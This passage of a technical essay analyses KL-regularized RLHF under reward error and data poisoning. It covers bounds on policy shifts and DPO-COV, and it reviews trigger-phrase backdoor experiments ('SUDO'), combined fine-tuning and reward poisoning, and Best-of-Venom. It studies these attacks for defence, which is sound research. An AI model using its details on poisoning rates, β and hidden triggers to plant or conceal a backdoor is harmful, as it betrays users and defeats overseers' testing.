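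Experiments with language models have matched the theory less closely. GX-Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave both answers a reward of 1. Across several KL coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which was already more likely under the starting model. The revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes such collapse to the objective itself, regardless of the training algorithm. This follows from the algebra when rewards are unequal and $\beta$ is small. The objective only partly explains the result for the two integers, because its optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, and a run that settles on 2 has moved away from that optimum.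 Something in the training process must account for the rest, perhaps random early fluctuations that later updates reinforced.

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose amounts to a reward error made on purpose. They pick a cut-off for good answers and choose as an anchor the good answer $z$ that the reference policy finds most likely. Every other good answer $y$ then gets the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

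which is exactly what the pairwise threshold requires for $y$ to become as likely as $z$. With this change, many of the runs on the two-integer task learned to produce 1s and 2s about equally often and still earned nearly full reward. The additions are very small. At $\beta = 0.01$, an answer fifteen times rarer than the anchor needs only 0.027 of extra reward to draw level. Both integers were common enough for training to sample them from the start, so the experiment can't tell us about very rare outputs. For outputs that training does sample, it suggests that reward changes of a few hundredths, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1, are enough to change which answer a trained language model gives.

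## Errors spread over many outputs

A learned reward model usually scores many outputs incorrectly, by different amounts, and we don't know the individual errors. Often we know only that no score is off by more than some limit. That limit is enough to bound how far the optimal policy can move, but the bounds are useful only when the errors are not much larger than $\beta$.

Write $\delta(y) = \tilde r(y) - r(y)$ for the error on output $y$, and suppose it is never larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. As with a single fixed error, the poisoned optimum is the clean optimum tilted a second time:

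$$\tilde\pi(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y)\,e^{\delta(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big]}.$$

The factor $e^{\delta(y)/\beta}$ lies between $e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}$ and $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. The denominator is an average of such factors, so it lies in the same interval. Dividing one by the other gives

$$e^{-2\varepsilon/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\tilde\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)} \;\le\; e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}.$$

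*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this as a lemma. One $\varepsilon$ in the exponent comes from the output's own reward and the other from the normalizing constant, which depends on the errors on all the other outputs. When $\varepsilon = \beta = 0.1$, an output with a clean probability of 0.001 becomes 2.71 times as likely if the scorer overrates it by 0.1 and scores everything else correctly. If the scorer also underrates everything else by 0.1, the output becomes 7.34 times as likely, just below the limit of $e^2 = 7.39$.

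### Only the spread of the errors matters

Since a constant added to every reward has no effect, what matters is the spread of the errors for a given prompt, $\Delta = \max\delta - \min\delta$. The quantity $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^{\delta/\beta}]$ lies between the smallest and the largest error, so $\delta(y)$ differs from it by at most $\Delta$, and

$$e^{-\Delta/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\tilde\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)} \;\le\; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

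Errors between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ have a spread of at most $2\varepsilon$, so the spread bound implies the lemma. It is much tighter when the errors are all in the same direction. If a scorer overrates outputs by between 0 and 1, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the lemma allows a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, while the spread bound allows $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

The same limit holds for the odds of any set of outputs. The errors multiply these odds by the average of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ inside the set divided by the average outside it, which is at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The ratio reaches this maximum when every output in the set has the largest error and every other output has the smallest. This is the fixed error of the previous section, so an attacker with a limited spread of errors cannot promote a given set more than the fixed error does.

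The limit on the odds also limits how much the set's probability can change. The largest possible change is $\tanh(\Delta/4\beta)$, which occurs when the probability goes from $1/(1+e^{\Delta/2\beta})$ to one minus that value.

### The KL divergence and the loss in the objective

To bound the distance between the two optima as a whole, we can use Hoeffding's lemma. If a random quantity $X$ always lies in an interval of length $L$, then

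$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{X-\mathbb{E}[X]}\big] \le \frac{L^2}{8}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the second derivative of $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}]$ with respect to $t$ is the variance of $X$ under the distribution tilted by $e^{tX}$. If $X$ lies in an interval of length $L$, it is never more than $L/2$ from the midpoint, so this variance is at most $L^2/4$. Integrating twice, from $t=0$ to $t=1$, gives the remaining factor of one half.

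Now write out the divergence from the formula for $\tilde\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi) = \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big] - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\delta]}{\beta}.$$

This is the left side of Hoeffding's lemma with $X = \delta/\beta$, which lies in an interval of length $\Delta/\beta$. The clean optimum is also the poisoned one tilted by $-\delta$, and $-\delta$ has the same spread, so the argument works in the other direction too. Both divergences are therefore at most $\Delta^2/(8\beta^2)$. The loss in the regularized objective is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as the first section showed, so

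$$J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{\Delta^2}{8\beta}.$$

Because the bound depends on the square of the spread, halving the spread divides the bound by four. Small errors have little effect because the clean optimum maximizes the objective, and a small move away from a maximum barely lowers the objective.

The largest divergence that a given spread allows again comes from one fixed error on one region. It equals $D - 1 - \log D$, where $D = \frac{\Delta/\beta}{1-e^{-\Delta/\beta}}$. The table compares this maximum with the bounds.

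| β | Spread Δ | Largest factor for one output | Largest change in a set's probability | Hoeffding bound on KL | Largest possible KL | Bound on objective loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.5 points | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 12.4 points | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5 points | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 24.5 points | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.0125 |
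| 0.1 | 0.5 | 148 | 84.8 points | 3.13 | 2.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 22,026 | 98.7 points | 12.5 | 6.70 | 1.25 |

The bounds are informative at $\beta = 1$, where errors with a spread of 1 can't change the probability of any set of outputs by more than 25 percentage points, however they are arranged. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same spread could take a set's probability from 0.7% to 99.3%, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The loss bound is also uninformative there. The log-ratio of the two policies never exceeds $\Delta/\beta$, so the loss can't exceed $\Delta$, and Hoeffding's bound is weaker than this limit once $\Delta$ is greater than $8\beta$. That threshold is 8 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.8 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value that GX-Chen and colleagues call commonly used, a spread of 0.01 exceeds it.

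These figures all assume the worst placement of the errors. In the fourth row, the worst case occurs when the errors affect a region with 34% of the clean optimum's probability. If the same error of 0.1 affects a region with 1%, the KL divergence is 0.0097, about a thirteenth of the bound. For small errors, the divergence is roughly the variance of $\delta$ under the clean optimum divided by $2\beta^2$, so errors on outputs that the clean optimum rarely produces contribute little. This protection weakens as $\beta$ falls. In the last row, the errors raise the worst region's probability from 0.04% to 90%.

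### An algorithm for corrupted comparisons

Chen and colleagues use the lemma to limit sampling error, not to measure the effect of corruption. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and some $R$, so the log-ratio of any two optimal policies is at most $2R/\beta$, and this limits how far an average over a finite sample can stray from its expected value. They model corruption as a change to the preference labels. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the first of two outputs with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the true rewards and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They add a number $\xi_i$ to the reward difference for the $i$-th pair. An honest label has $\xi_i = 0$, and a large $|\xi_i|$ nearly determines the label. The corruption may follow any pattern, and its size is the sum of all the $|\xi_i|$.

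Their algorithm, DPO-COV, is DPO with three additions. The first keeps the probability of the preferred outputs in the data high, which discourages the policy from drifting to outputs the data don't cover. The second applies a small penalty $\omega$ to every token. The third estimates a $\xi_i$ for each pair and adds a penalty $\lambda|\xi_i|$, so that the estimate stays at zero unless the label is hard to explain without a nonzero $\xi_i$.

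The estimate has a closed form. It is zero unless the rewards implied by the current policy give the recorded label a probability below $1-\lambda$; otherwise it is just large enough to raise the probability to $1-\lambda$. In ordinary DPO, a label's pull on the reward difference approaches 1 as the label's probability under the model falls toward 0. With the estimate substituted into the loss, the pull never exceeds $\lambda$. The full algorithm's experiments use $\lambda = 0.7$, a mild correction that affects only labels with a model probability below 30% and lowers their maximum pull from 1 to 0.7. A variant with the corruption term alone uses $\lambda = 0.1$, which gives every label with a model probability below 90% the same weak pull of 0.1.

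A small systematic error in the reward can have a large effect on the policy. The experiments use a length penalty of $\omega = 0.0005$ per token with $\beta = 0.05$. An unwanted bonus of the same size would raise an answer's reward by 0.5 for every thousand extra tokens, which at this $\beta$ would multiply its probability relative to the shorter answer by about 22,000.

The paper's main theorem bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, measured by the regularized objective with the length charge included. With $N$ pairs, the shortfall is, with high probability, at most

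$$\frac{(G^2+1)(3+e^R)}{\sqrt N}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i|\xi_i| + C}.$$

Here $G$ is larger when the data cover the ideal policy's outputs poorly, and $C$ depends on how varied the candidate reward functions are and on the required confidence. If the total corruption grows no faster than $\log N$, the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as with clean data.

If a fixed fraction of the labels is bad, the total corruption grows in proportion to $N$ and the bound stops shrinking. Suppose $R = 1$, someone flips a quarter of the labels, and the true rewards in each of those pairs differ by 0.5. Flipping a label is equivalent to setting $\xi_i$ to twice the reward difference, so each flipped label contributes 1 to the sum. The bound is then at least 2.9 for any amount of data, but the loss can't exceed 2 anyway, because the difference between two reward functions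 with values between 0 and 1 has a spread of at most 2.

The theorem also requires $\lambda \ge \sigma(R)$, which makes every estimate of $\xi_i$ zero, so the corruption term has no effect. The closed form gives a nonzero estimate only when a label's model probability is below $1-\lambda$, and when rewards lie between 0 and $R$, that probability is always at least $1-\sigma(R)$. The guarantee therefore holds equally for the algorithm without the corruption term. It comes from the limit on total corruption and isn't evidence that estimating the $\xi_i$ helps. In the experiments, the implied rewards aren't restricted to this range, so the estimates can be nonzero.

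In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on a public preference dataset, first with its original labels and then with a random 25% of them changed. The scores are length-adjusted win rates against a version of GPT-4. The model scored 4.92% before this training.

| Method | Original labels | 25% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV | 7.61% | 6.50% |
| Corruption term only | 7.04% | 6.80% |
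| Length charge only | 7.30% | 6.38% |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% |
| Coverage term only | 5.50% | 5.92% |

With changed labels, the two methods that include the corruption term score highest, which fits the paper's claim that they are more robust. But DPO-COV's score also drops the most, by 1.1 points compared with 0.3 for ordinary DPO, and the variant with only the corruption term overtakes it. The differences are small and come without error bars. Random changes are also a mild test because they don't push the model towards any particular behaviour.

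### The KL penalty as an imaginary adversary

Other work claims that regularized policies are robust to changes in the reward without any special algorithm. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version of this claim, and Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which reward changes it covers. If this robustness extended to poisoning, it would improve on the bounds above.

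Fix a policy $\pi$ and imagine an adversary who subtracts an amount $a(y)$ from the reward of each output. The adversary may choose any $a$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{a/\beta}\big] \le 1.$$

To see how much harm this allows, tilt the reference policy by $a$. The KL divergence from $\pi$ to the tilted policy can't be negative, and writing it out gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[a] \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{a/\beta}\big].$$

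The last term is zero or negative for any permitted $a$, so the adversary can lower the average reward by at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the penalty. Choosing $a = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ lowers it by the full amount. So $J(\pi)$ is the average reward that $\pi$ earns after the worst permitted change, and maximizing $J$ finds the policy for which this worst-case reward is highest. The formulas in Brekelmans and colleagues look different because their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one used here.

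At the optimum, the worst change leaves every output with the same reward, $\beta\log Z$. In the three-output example at $\beta = 1$, the adversary lowers A by 0.18, raises B by 0.82 and lowers C by 1.18, so all three end at 0.82. Husain and colleagues also prove that a regularized optimum is an ordinary reward-maximizing policy for the worst-case reward. For a single prompt with a KL penalty, this result doesn't single out a policy, because every policy maximizes a reward that is the same for all outputs.

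The guarantee covers only a limited set of reward changes. If the adversary lowers the reward of some outputs, it must raise the reward of others, because otherwise the average of $e^{a/\beta}$ would exceed 1. This constraint also prevents the average reward under the reference policy from falling. A larger $\beta$ permits larger changes but lowers the guaranteed amount, because $J$ includes the penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate both effects in a small grid world with a prize and water to avoid.

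### Why the guarantee fails against poisoning

The adversary changes the reward after the policy is fixed, whereas a poisoner changes the reward that determines the policy. Suppose the true reward is 0 on $S$ and 1 elsewhere, with $q = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The clean optimum gives $S$ a probability of about $4.5\times10^{-8}$. If the adversary then raises or lowers the reward on $S$ by 2, the policy's average reward changes by less than one ten-millionth. If a poisoner raises it by 2 before training, the probability of $S$ becomes 95.7%, as in the earlier table, and the average true reward falls from almost 1 to 0.043.

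We can try to recover the guarantee by reversing the roles of the true and corrupted rewards. The poisoned policy is optimal for the corrupted reward, so we can treat the true reward as the later change, with $a = \delta$. An error that only raises scores violates the adversary's condition, but subtracting a suitable constant from every corrupted reward fixes that without affecting the policy. The theorem then guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.004 in this example. This bound is correct but useless, since the reference policy averages 0.999 without any reward training.

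Husain and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles poisoning. They trained policies on two simulated control tasks with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. They added about 5 to every reward of $-5$ or below in a pendulum task, and about 3 to every reward of 0 or below in a running task, so that poor behaviour looked better than it was. When they measured performance on the true reward, some regularization gave better results than none in both tasks, but too much made them worse.

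This is evidence that regularization can help when the training reward is wrong, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Entropy also improves exploration, and without matching runs on the unaltered reward we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from that. The tilting formula also doesn't imply that stronger regularization helps in general. In the earlier example where the scorer overrates B by 1.5, the weakest penalty gives the best result.

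## A reward error that appears only with a trigger phrase

So far the prompt has stayed fixed. An attacker may prefer an error that depends on the prompt, so that the scorer rates answers to ordinary prompts correctly but overrates harmful answers whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase, the *trigger*. A model that behaves normally without the trigger and harmfully with it has a *backdoor*. The tilting formula covers this case with almost no extra algebra, but it makes the attack look easier than it was in the main experiment. Most of this section is about that difference.

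### Each prompt has its own optimum

Training maximizes an average of the earlier objective over many prompts:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x w(x)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big),$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of training prompts equal to $x$. If the policy can have a separate distribution for each prompt, we can maximize each term on its own. The weight $w(x)$ multiplies reward and penalty alike, so it doesn't move the maximum as long as it is positive. A question and the same question with the trigger appended count as two different prompts. An error confined to triggered prompts therefore leaves the ideal policy on every other prompt exactly as it was.

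Suppose $S$ is the set of harmful answers and the error of 2 in the earlier example ($q = 0.001$, $g = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$) applies only to triggered prompts. The probability of a harmful answer is then 95.7% with the trigger and about one in 22 million without it, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger would almost never see one. The average KL divergence also does little to reveal the error. The divergence is 6.4 on triggered prompts, but if only one training prompt in a thousand has the trigger, that adds only 0.0064 to the average.

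The share of poisoned data affects the ideal policy only through $\Delta$, which is usually larger when the reward model learns from more poisoned examples. In actual training, the share also determines how often the policy is trained on triggered prompts. If the trigger never appears during reinforcement learning, the objective has no term for triggered prompts, so the policy's behaviour on them doesn't affect the objective's value.

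Real models share weights across prompts, so training on one prompt affects their answers to others. This can help the attacker by spreading the backdoor to triggered prompts that were not in the training data. It can also expose the attack by spreading harmful behaviour to prompts without the trigger. We can't use the formula to predict how large either effect will be.

### Flipped labels and a secret word

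Rando and Tramèr (2023) ran the standard test of this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulating a malicious annotator in an RLHF pipeline. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. For a random subset of the roughly 42,500 examples, they appended the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They fitted reward models to the poisoned dataset, then trained policies against them using PPO with a KL penalty. The attack depends on having triggered prompts in the PPO stage, which reused the prompts from the poisoned dataset.

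The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the less harmful answer higher.

| Share of examples poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
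| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

About 210 poisoned examples were enough to make the 7B reward model prefer the more harmful answer in most triggered pairs. Its accuracy without the trigger didn't fall. At 4% or 5% poisoning, the model reversed nearly all of the unpoisoned model's judgments on triggered pairs; an exact reversal would score 26.7%.

The policies were much harder to poison. The researchers generated answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then scored them with a clean reward model. After one epoch of PPO, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and was stronger at 10% for both model sizes. At 4%, the published sample answers to triggered prompts are still mostly refusals or evasions.

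A poisoning rate of 3% was enough to produce a backdoor in two variants. One ran PPO for two epochs (passes through the prompts) instead of one. The other poisoned only conversations about murder, and its backdoor worked well on that topic but not on most others.

When the attack succeeded, it also worked on prompts and topics that the models had not seen in training. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, without PPO, did not produce a backdoor that generalized this way. Rando and Tramèr conclude that reinforcement learning causes the generalization. A formula that treats each prompt separately can't explain this effect.

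Behaviour without the trigger is a partial check on the prompt-by-prompt result. Average harmlessness scores on ordinary prompts held up as the poisoning rate rose, as the formula predicts. But the formula also predicts that the whole distribution of answers stays the same, and the sample answers suggest that it didn't. At 10% poisoning, many answers to untriggered prompts consist only of an ellipsis, which a harmlessness scorer is unlikely to penalise. The poison may not have caused the ellipses, since the unpoisoned baseline often replied "Sorry, what?" and the researchers describe RLHF as a brittle process.

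### Why the policy can lag behind the reward model

Reward-model accuracy is a poor guide to $\Delta$. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks outputs, not on how far apart it scores them. Suppose one poisoned reward model scores every harmful answer 0.1 higher than every harmless one on triggered prompts, and another scores it 2 higher. Both have an accuracy of zero on those prompts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first multiplies the reference odds of a harmful answer by 2.7 and the second by 485 million. If the reference model gives a harmful answer one time in a million, harmful answers remain very rare under the first reward model but make up 99.8% of answers under the second.

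Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward models misranked triggered pairs by wider margins as the poisoning rate rose. So the net advantage of harmful answers, $\Delta - g$, may have passed the half-mass threshold between 4% and 5% poisoning. With a small $\beta$ that transition is abrupt, so the formula is compatible with a sudden onset. But they normalized the margins before plotting them, so we can't read $\Delta$ off the plot in units comparable with $\beta$. The margins also come from pairs of answers that other models wrote. During PPO the reward model scores the policy's own answers, and its errors on those may be different.

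Training may also stop before it gets near the optimum. A simple model shows how the speed depends on the quantities in the formula. Suppose that one adjustable number, the log-odds $\ell$ of a harmful answer, governs all triggered prompts, and that rewards are constant inside and outside $S$. Let $f$ be the share of training prompts with the trigger, $m = \Delta - g$ the net advantage of harmful answers, $u$ their current probability and $\ell_0$ their log-odds under the reference policy. Gradient ascent on $J$ then gives

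$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = f\,u(1-u)\,\big[m - \beta(\ell-\ell_0)\big].$$

Movement stops when the bracket is zero, at $\ell = \ell_0 + m/\beta$, which is the log-odds formula again. The share $f$ affects the speed but not this end point. The speed also depends on $u$, which starts at $q$. If we ignore the penalty, harmful answers reach a probability of one half in a time of roughly $1/(f\,m\,q)$, and the penalty makes this time longer.

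Making harmful answers a thousand times rarer under the reference model raises the reward error needed to give them half the ideal policy's probability by only $6.9\beta$, but it makes training take about a thousand times as long. PPO rescales its updates, so the exact factor may not hold in a real run.

Razin and colleagues prove a related result for language models in general. The time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the reward among the initial policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts. On a triggered prompt in the simple model, the variance is $q(1-q)m^2$, which is tiny when harmful answers are rare. But the theorem doesn't guarantee slow progress on triggered prompts, because ordinary prompts may raise the average.

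All of this assumes exact gradients, but training estimates them from sampled answers, and an answer that is never sampled can't be rewarded. If $q = 10^{-6}$, then 100,000 samples contain 0.1 harmful answers on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. With $m = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would still give harmful answers a probability of 99.8%. A policy that doesn't change at all when the trigger appears falls short of the optimum by 0.62 on each triggered prompt. If 5% of prompts have the trigger, the overall objective is 0.03 below its optimum, which would be hard to notice in a training log.

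At 5% poisoning, one pass through the dataset contains about 2,130 triggered prompts. If PPO draws one answer for each, we should expect to see a harmful answer only if the average probability of one is at least about 1 in 2,130. Because the prompts share weights, rewarding a harmful answer on one can then make harmful answers more likely on the others. Partly compliant answers may also score slightly higher than refusals and move the policy towards $S$ in steps. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety-trained models still have harmful behaviours in the tail of their output distribution, and that drawing more samples makes them appear.

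The test may exaggerate how abruptly the backdoor appears. The researchers generated answers greedily, taking the most probable token at every step. A policy that starts a harmful answer 30% of the time and a refusal 70% of the time may look completely safe under this test. The backdoor shows up only once the harmful tokens are the most likely ones.

### What the experiment can separate

Ranking accuracy can't explain the difference between 4% and 5%. The 7B reward model scored 30.4% at one rate and 28.2% at the other, on about 2,200 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. Between 3% and 4%, the 13B results move in the opposite direction from what accuracy would explain. Something else must have differed between the policies that acquired the backdoor and those that didn't, unless the difference was chance variation between runs.

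The two-epoch run is more informative because it changes the amount of training but not the poisoning rate. If longer training against the same reward produces a backdoor, the optimal policy for that reward probably has a backdoor, and one epoch was too short to reach it. A second epoch adds both updates and samples, so we can't tell from the result which was lacking.

The number of triggered prompts used in training can't be the whole explanation, though. Two epochs at 3% poisoning included about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than the 2,130 in one epoch at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. A smaller error in the reward model may explain the remaining difference.

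The single-topic attack separates much less. At a 3% poisoning rate, its reward model had an accuracy of 30.2% on triggered pairs, compared with 38.2% for random poisoning, so the two attacks also differed in their rewards. The single-topic attack's triggered prompts also resembled each other more, which probably made it easier for the policy to generalize across them.

The paper mainly compares poisoning rates, but raising the rate changes at least two things at once. It makes the reward model more confident in its errors and gives the policy more triggered prompts to learn from, as the researchers note. It may also have changed $q$, because they had put poisoned examples into the supervised fine-tuning data used to train the reference model. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to use the same poisoned reward model and reference model throughout, vary only the share of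 triggered prompts during PPO, and measure how likely harmful answers were at the start.

### When the reference model is poisoned too

Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that they poisoned the fine-tuning data for simplicity and that the attack also works with benign data. Poisoning the fine-tuning data changes $q$, poisoning the reward changes $\Delta$, and the two effects add in the log-odds formula. When $q$ is small, making $S$ a thousand times more likely in the reference model adds $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ to the log-odds, the same as an extra reward of $6.9\beta$. That is 0.69 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.1 at $\beta = 0.3$.

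A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This limits the damage from a corrupted reward if the reference model is clean, but if the reference model is poisoned, it makes the backdoor harder to remove with a correct reward. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the reference model's probability of a harmful answer to 90% on triggered prompts, and the true reward rates harmful answers 2 units below harmless ones. Training on the true reward lowers that probability to 1.1% at $\beta = 0.3$ but only to 55% at $\beta = 1$.

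Poisoning the reference model and poisoning the reward can succeed together even when each fails alone. The table uses $\beta = 0.3$. On triggered prompts, the clean reference model gives harmful answers a probability of one in a million, and the poisoned model gives them 90%. The clean reward is 2 units lower for harmful answers than for harmless ones, and the poisoned reward is 2 units higher.

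| Reference model | Reward | Log-odds of a harmful answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | −20.5 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Poisoned | Clean | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| Clean | Poisoned | −7.1 | 0.08% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | +8.9 | 99.99% |

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found this pattern in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models, using the same Anthropic preference data. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. PPO with a clean reward model, at $\beta = 0.3$, brought that rate close to zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data and none of the fine-tuning data also left the rate close to zero. When both datasets were poisoned, the backdoor was strong in the larger models, but the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted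 it even when 10% of the reward data was poisoned.

The researchers call the two attacks complementary, because neither works without the other. Their effects on the log-odds may add, as in the table, with only the sum large enough to make harmful answers likely. But the table's rewards are invented, and sampling would explain the result just as well. A poisoned reference model produces harmful answers from the first batch, so PPO can reinforce them, whereas a clean one may never produce any. Much longer training from the clean reference model would help decide between these explanations. The backdoor should eventually appear if sampling was the obstacle, and stay rare if the optimum itself gives harmful answers little probability.

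The result for poisoned rewards alone is hard to reconcile with the footnote by Rando and Tramèr, possibly because Sanderson and colleagues included 4,500 refusal examples in their fine-tuning data. Those examples probably made harmful answers much rarer in their clean reference model. The two experiments also used different base models, triggers and measures of success, and the later one trained only a small set of added weights during PPO. I would not assume the footnote holds for current models.

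Another result from Sanderson and colleagues fits the formula. They used different triggers in the fine-tuning data and the reward data, so each attack affected a different set of prompts and their effects never added up on the same prompt. After PPO on Llama-3, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the reward trigger had almost none. The poisoning rates were lower than in the main experiment, so the comparison isn't exact.

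In the other, a stage of clean DPO came between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO. It largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward did not restore it. The DPO model is the reference for PPO, so the two tilts combine. DPO used $\beta = 0.1$ and PPO used 0.3, so one unit of reward moves the log-odds three times as far in the DPO stage. Applying the clean reward from the table in the DPO stage and the poisoned one in the PPO stage gives log-odds of $2.2 - 20 + 6.7 = -11.1$, or about one harmful answer in 69,000. With the same $\beta$ in both stages, the two tilts would cancel and the ideal policy would return to 90%. A clean intermediate stage therefore protects the model only if its tilt is strong enough compared with the later one.

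Poison in the reference model matters even without a trigger or a KL penalty. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) created preference pairs that favoured answers praising or criticizing a chosen company, group or other entity. They added these poisoned examples to both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data. They then applied best-of-N selection with 32 answers per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. In most of their experiments, one round at least doubled how often the model gave the favoured answers.

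Selecting from 32 samples can't produce an answer that isn't among them, so each round can multiply the frequency of a rare behaviour by at most 32. A behaviour that starts at 1% appears at least once in the samples for about 28% of prompts, while one that starts at one in a million appears for only 0.003%. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data for the two models weakened the attack, as we'd expect if the poisoned fine-tuning had supplied the examples that were then selected.

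### The missing experiment on β

A direct test of the formula would train policies against one fixed poisoned reward model at several values of $\beta$ and measure how often the backdoor appears. We know of no experiment from 2024 to 2026 that does this with PPO or a similar algorithm.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest experiment in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on the same Anthropic data, with 4% or 5% of the labels poisoned, and varied $\beta$. A lower $\beta$ gave a stronger backdoor at both rates, which is the direction the formula predicts when the net advantage of harmful answers is positive. They plot the results but don't list the values. The experiment can't test the predicted size of the effect, because DPO has no separate reward model to hold fixed and $\beta$ also changes how strongly each label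 affects the policy during training.

Comparing different experiments doesn't fill the gap. Sanderson and colleagues produced a fully effective backdoor by poisoning 2% of the DPO data, without any help from fine-tuning, while poisoning 5% of the reward data for PPO did almost nothing. DPO had the smaller $\beta$, but it also learns directly from the harmful answers in the dataset, whereas PPO has to sample them. Pathmanathan and colleagues ran both algorithms at $\beta = 0.1$ with 10% of the labels poisoned at random, and found similar backdoors. At the extreme, *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on coding agents whose reinforcement-learning stage had no KL penalty. The attack began with supervised fine-tuning, and it worked more consistently with 50% of the data poisoned than with 25%. The experiments used only one value of $\beta$, so they can't show what a penalty would have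 changed.

The missing experiment could test whether a plot of the backdoor's log-odds against $1/\beta$ is a straight line, as it should be if rewards are roughly constant inside and outside $S$. The slope should be the net advantage $\Delta - g$, and the intercept should be the log-odds under the reference model. With $q = 10^{-6}$ and a net advantage of 2, about one in 18,000 answers should be harmful at $\beta = 0.5$, 2.2% at $\beta = 0.2$, half at $\beta = 0.145$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model almost never produces a harmful answer, I expect real runs to fall well below this line at small $\beta$, because the optimum there depends on answers that training is unlikely to sample.

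## Poisoned preference labels and the policy an attacker wants

An attacker who changes some of people's choices between outputs changes the reward that RLHF fits to them. The size of the change follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, $P = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $P$ is the probability that people prefer the first output. Solving for the rewards gives

$$r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

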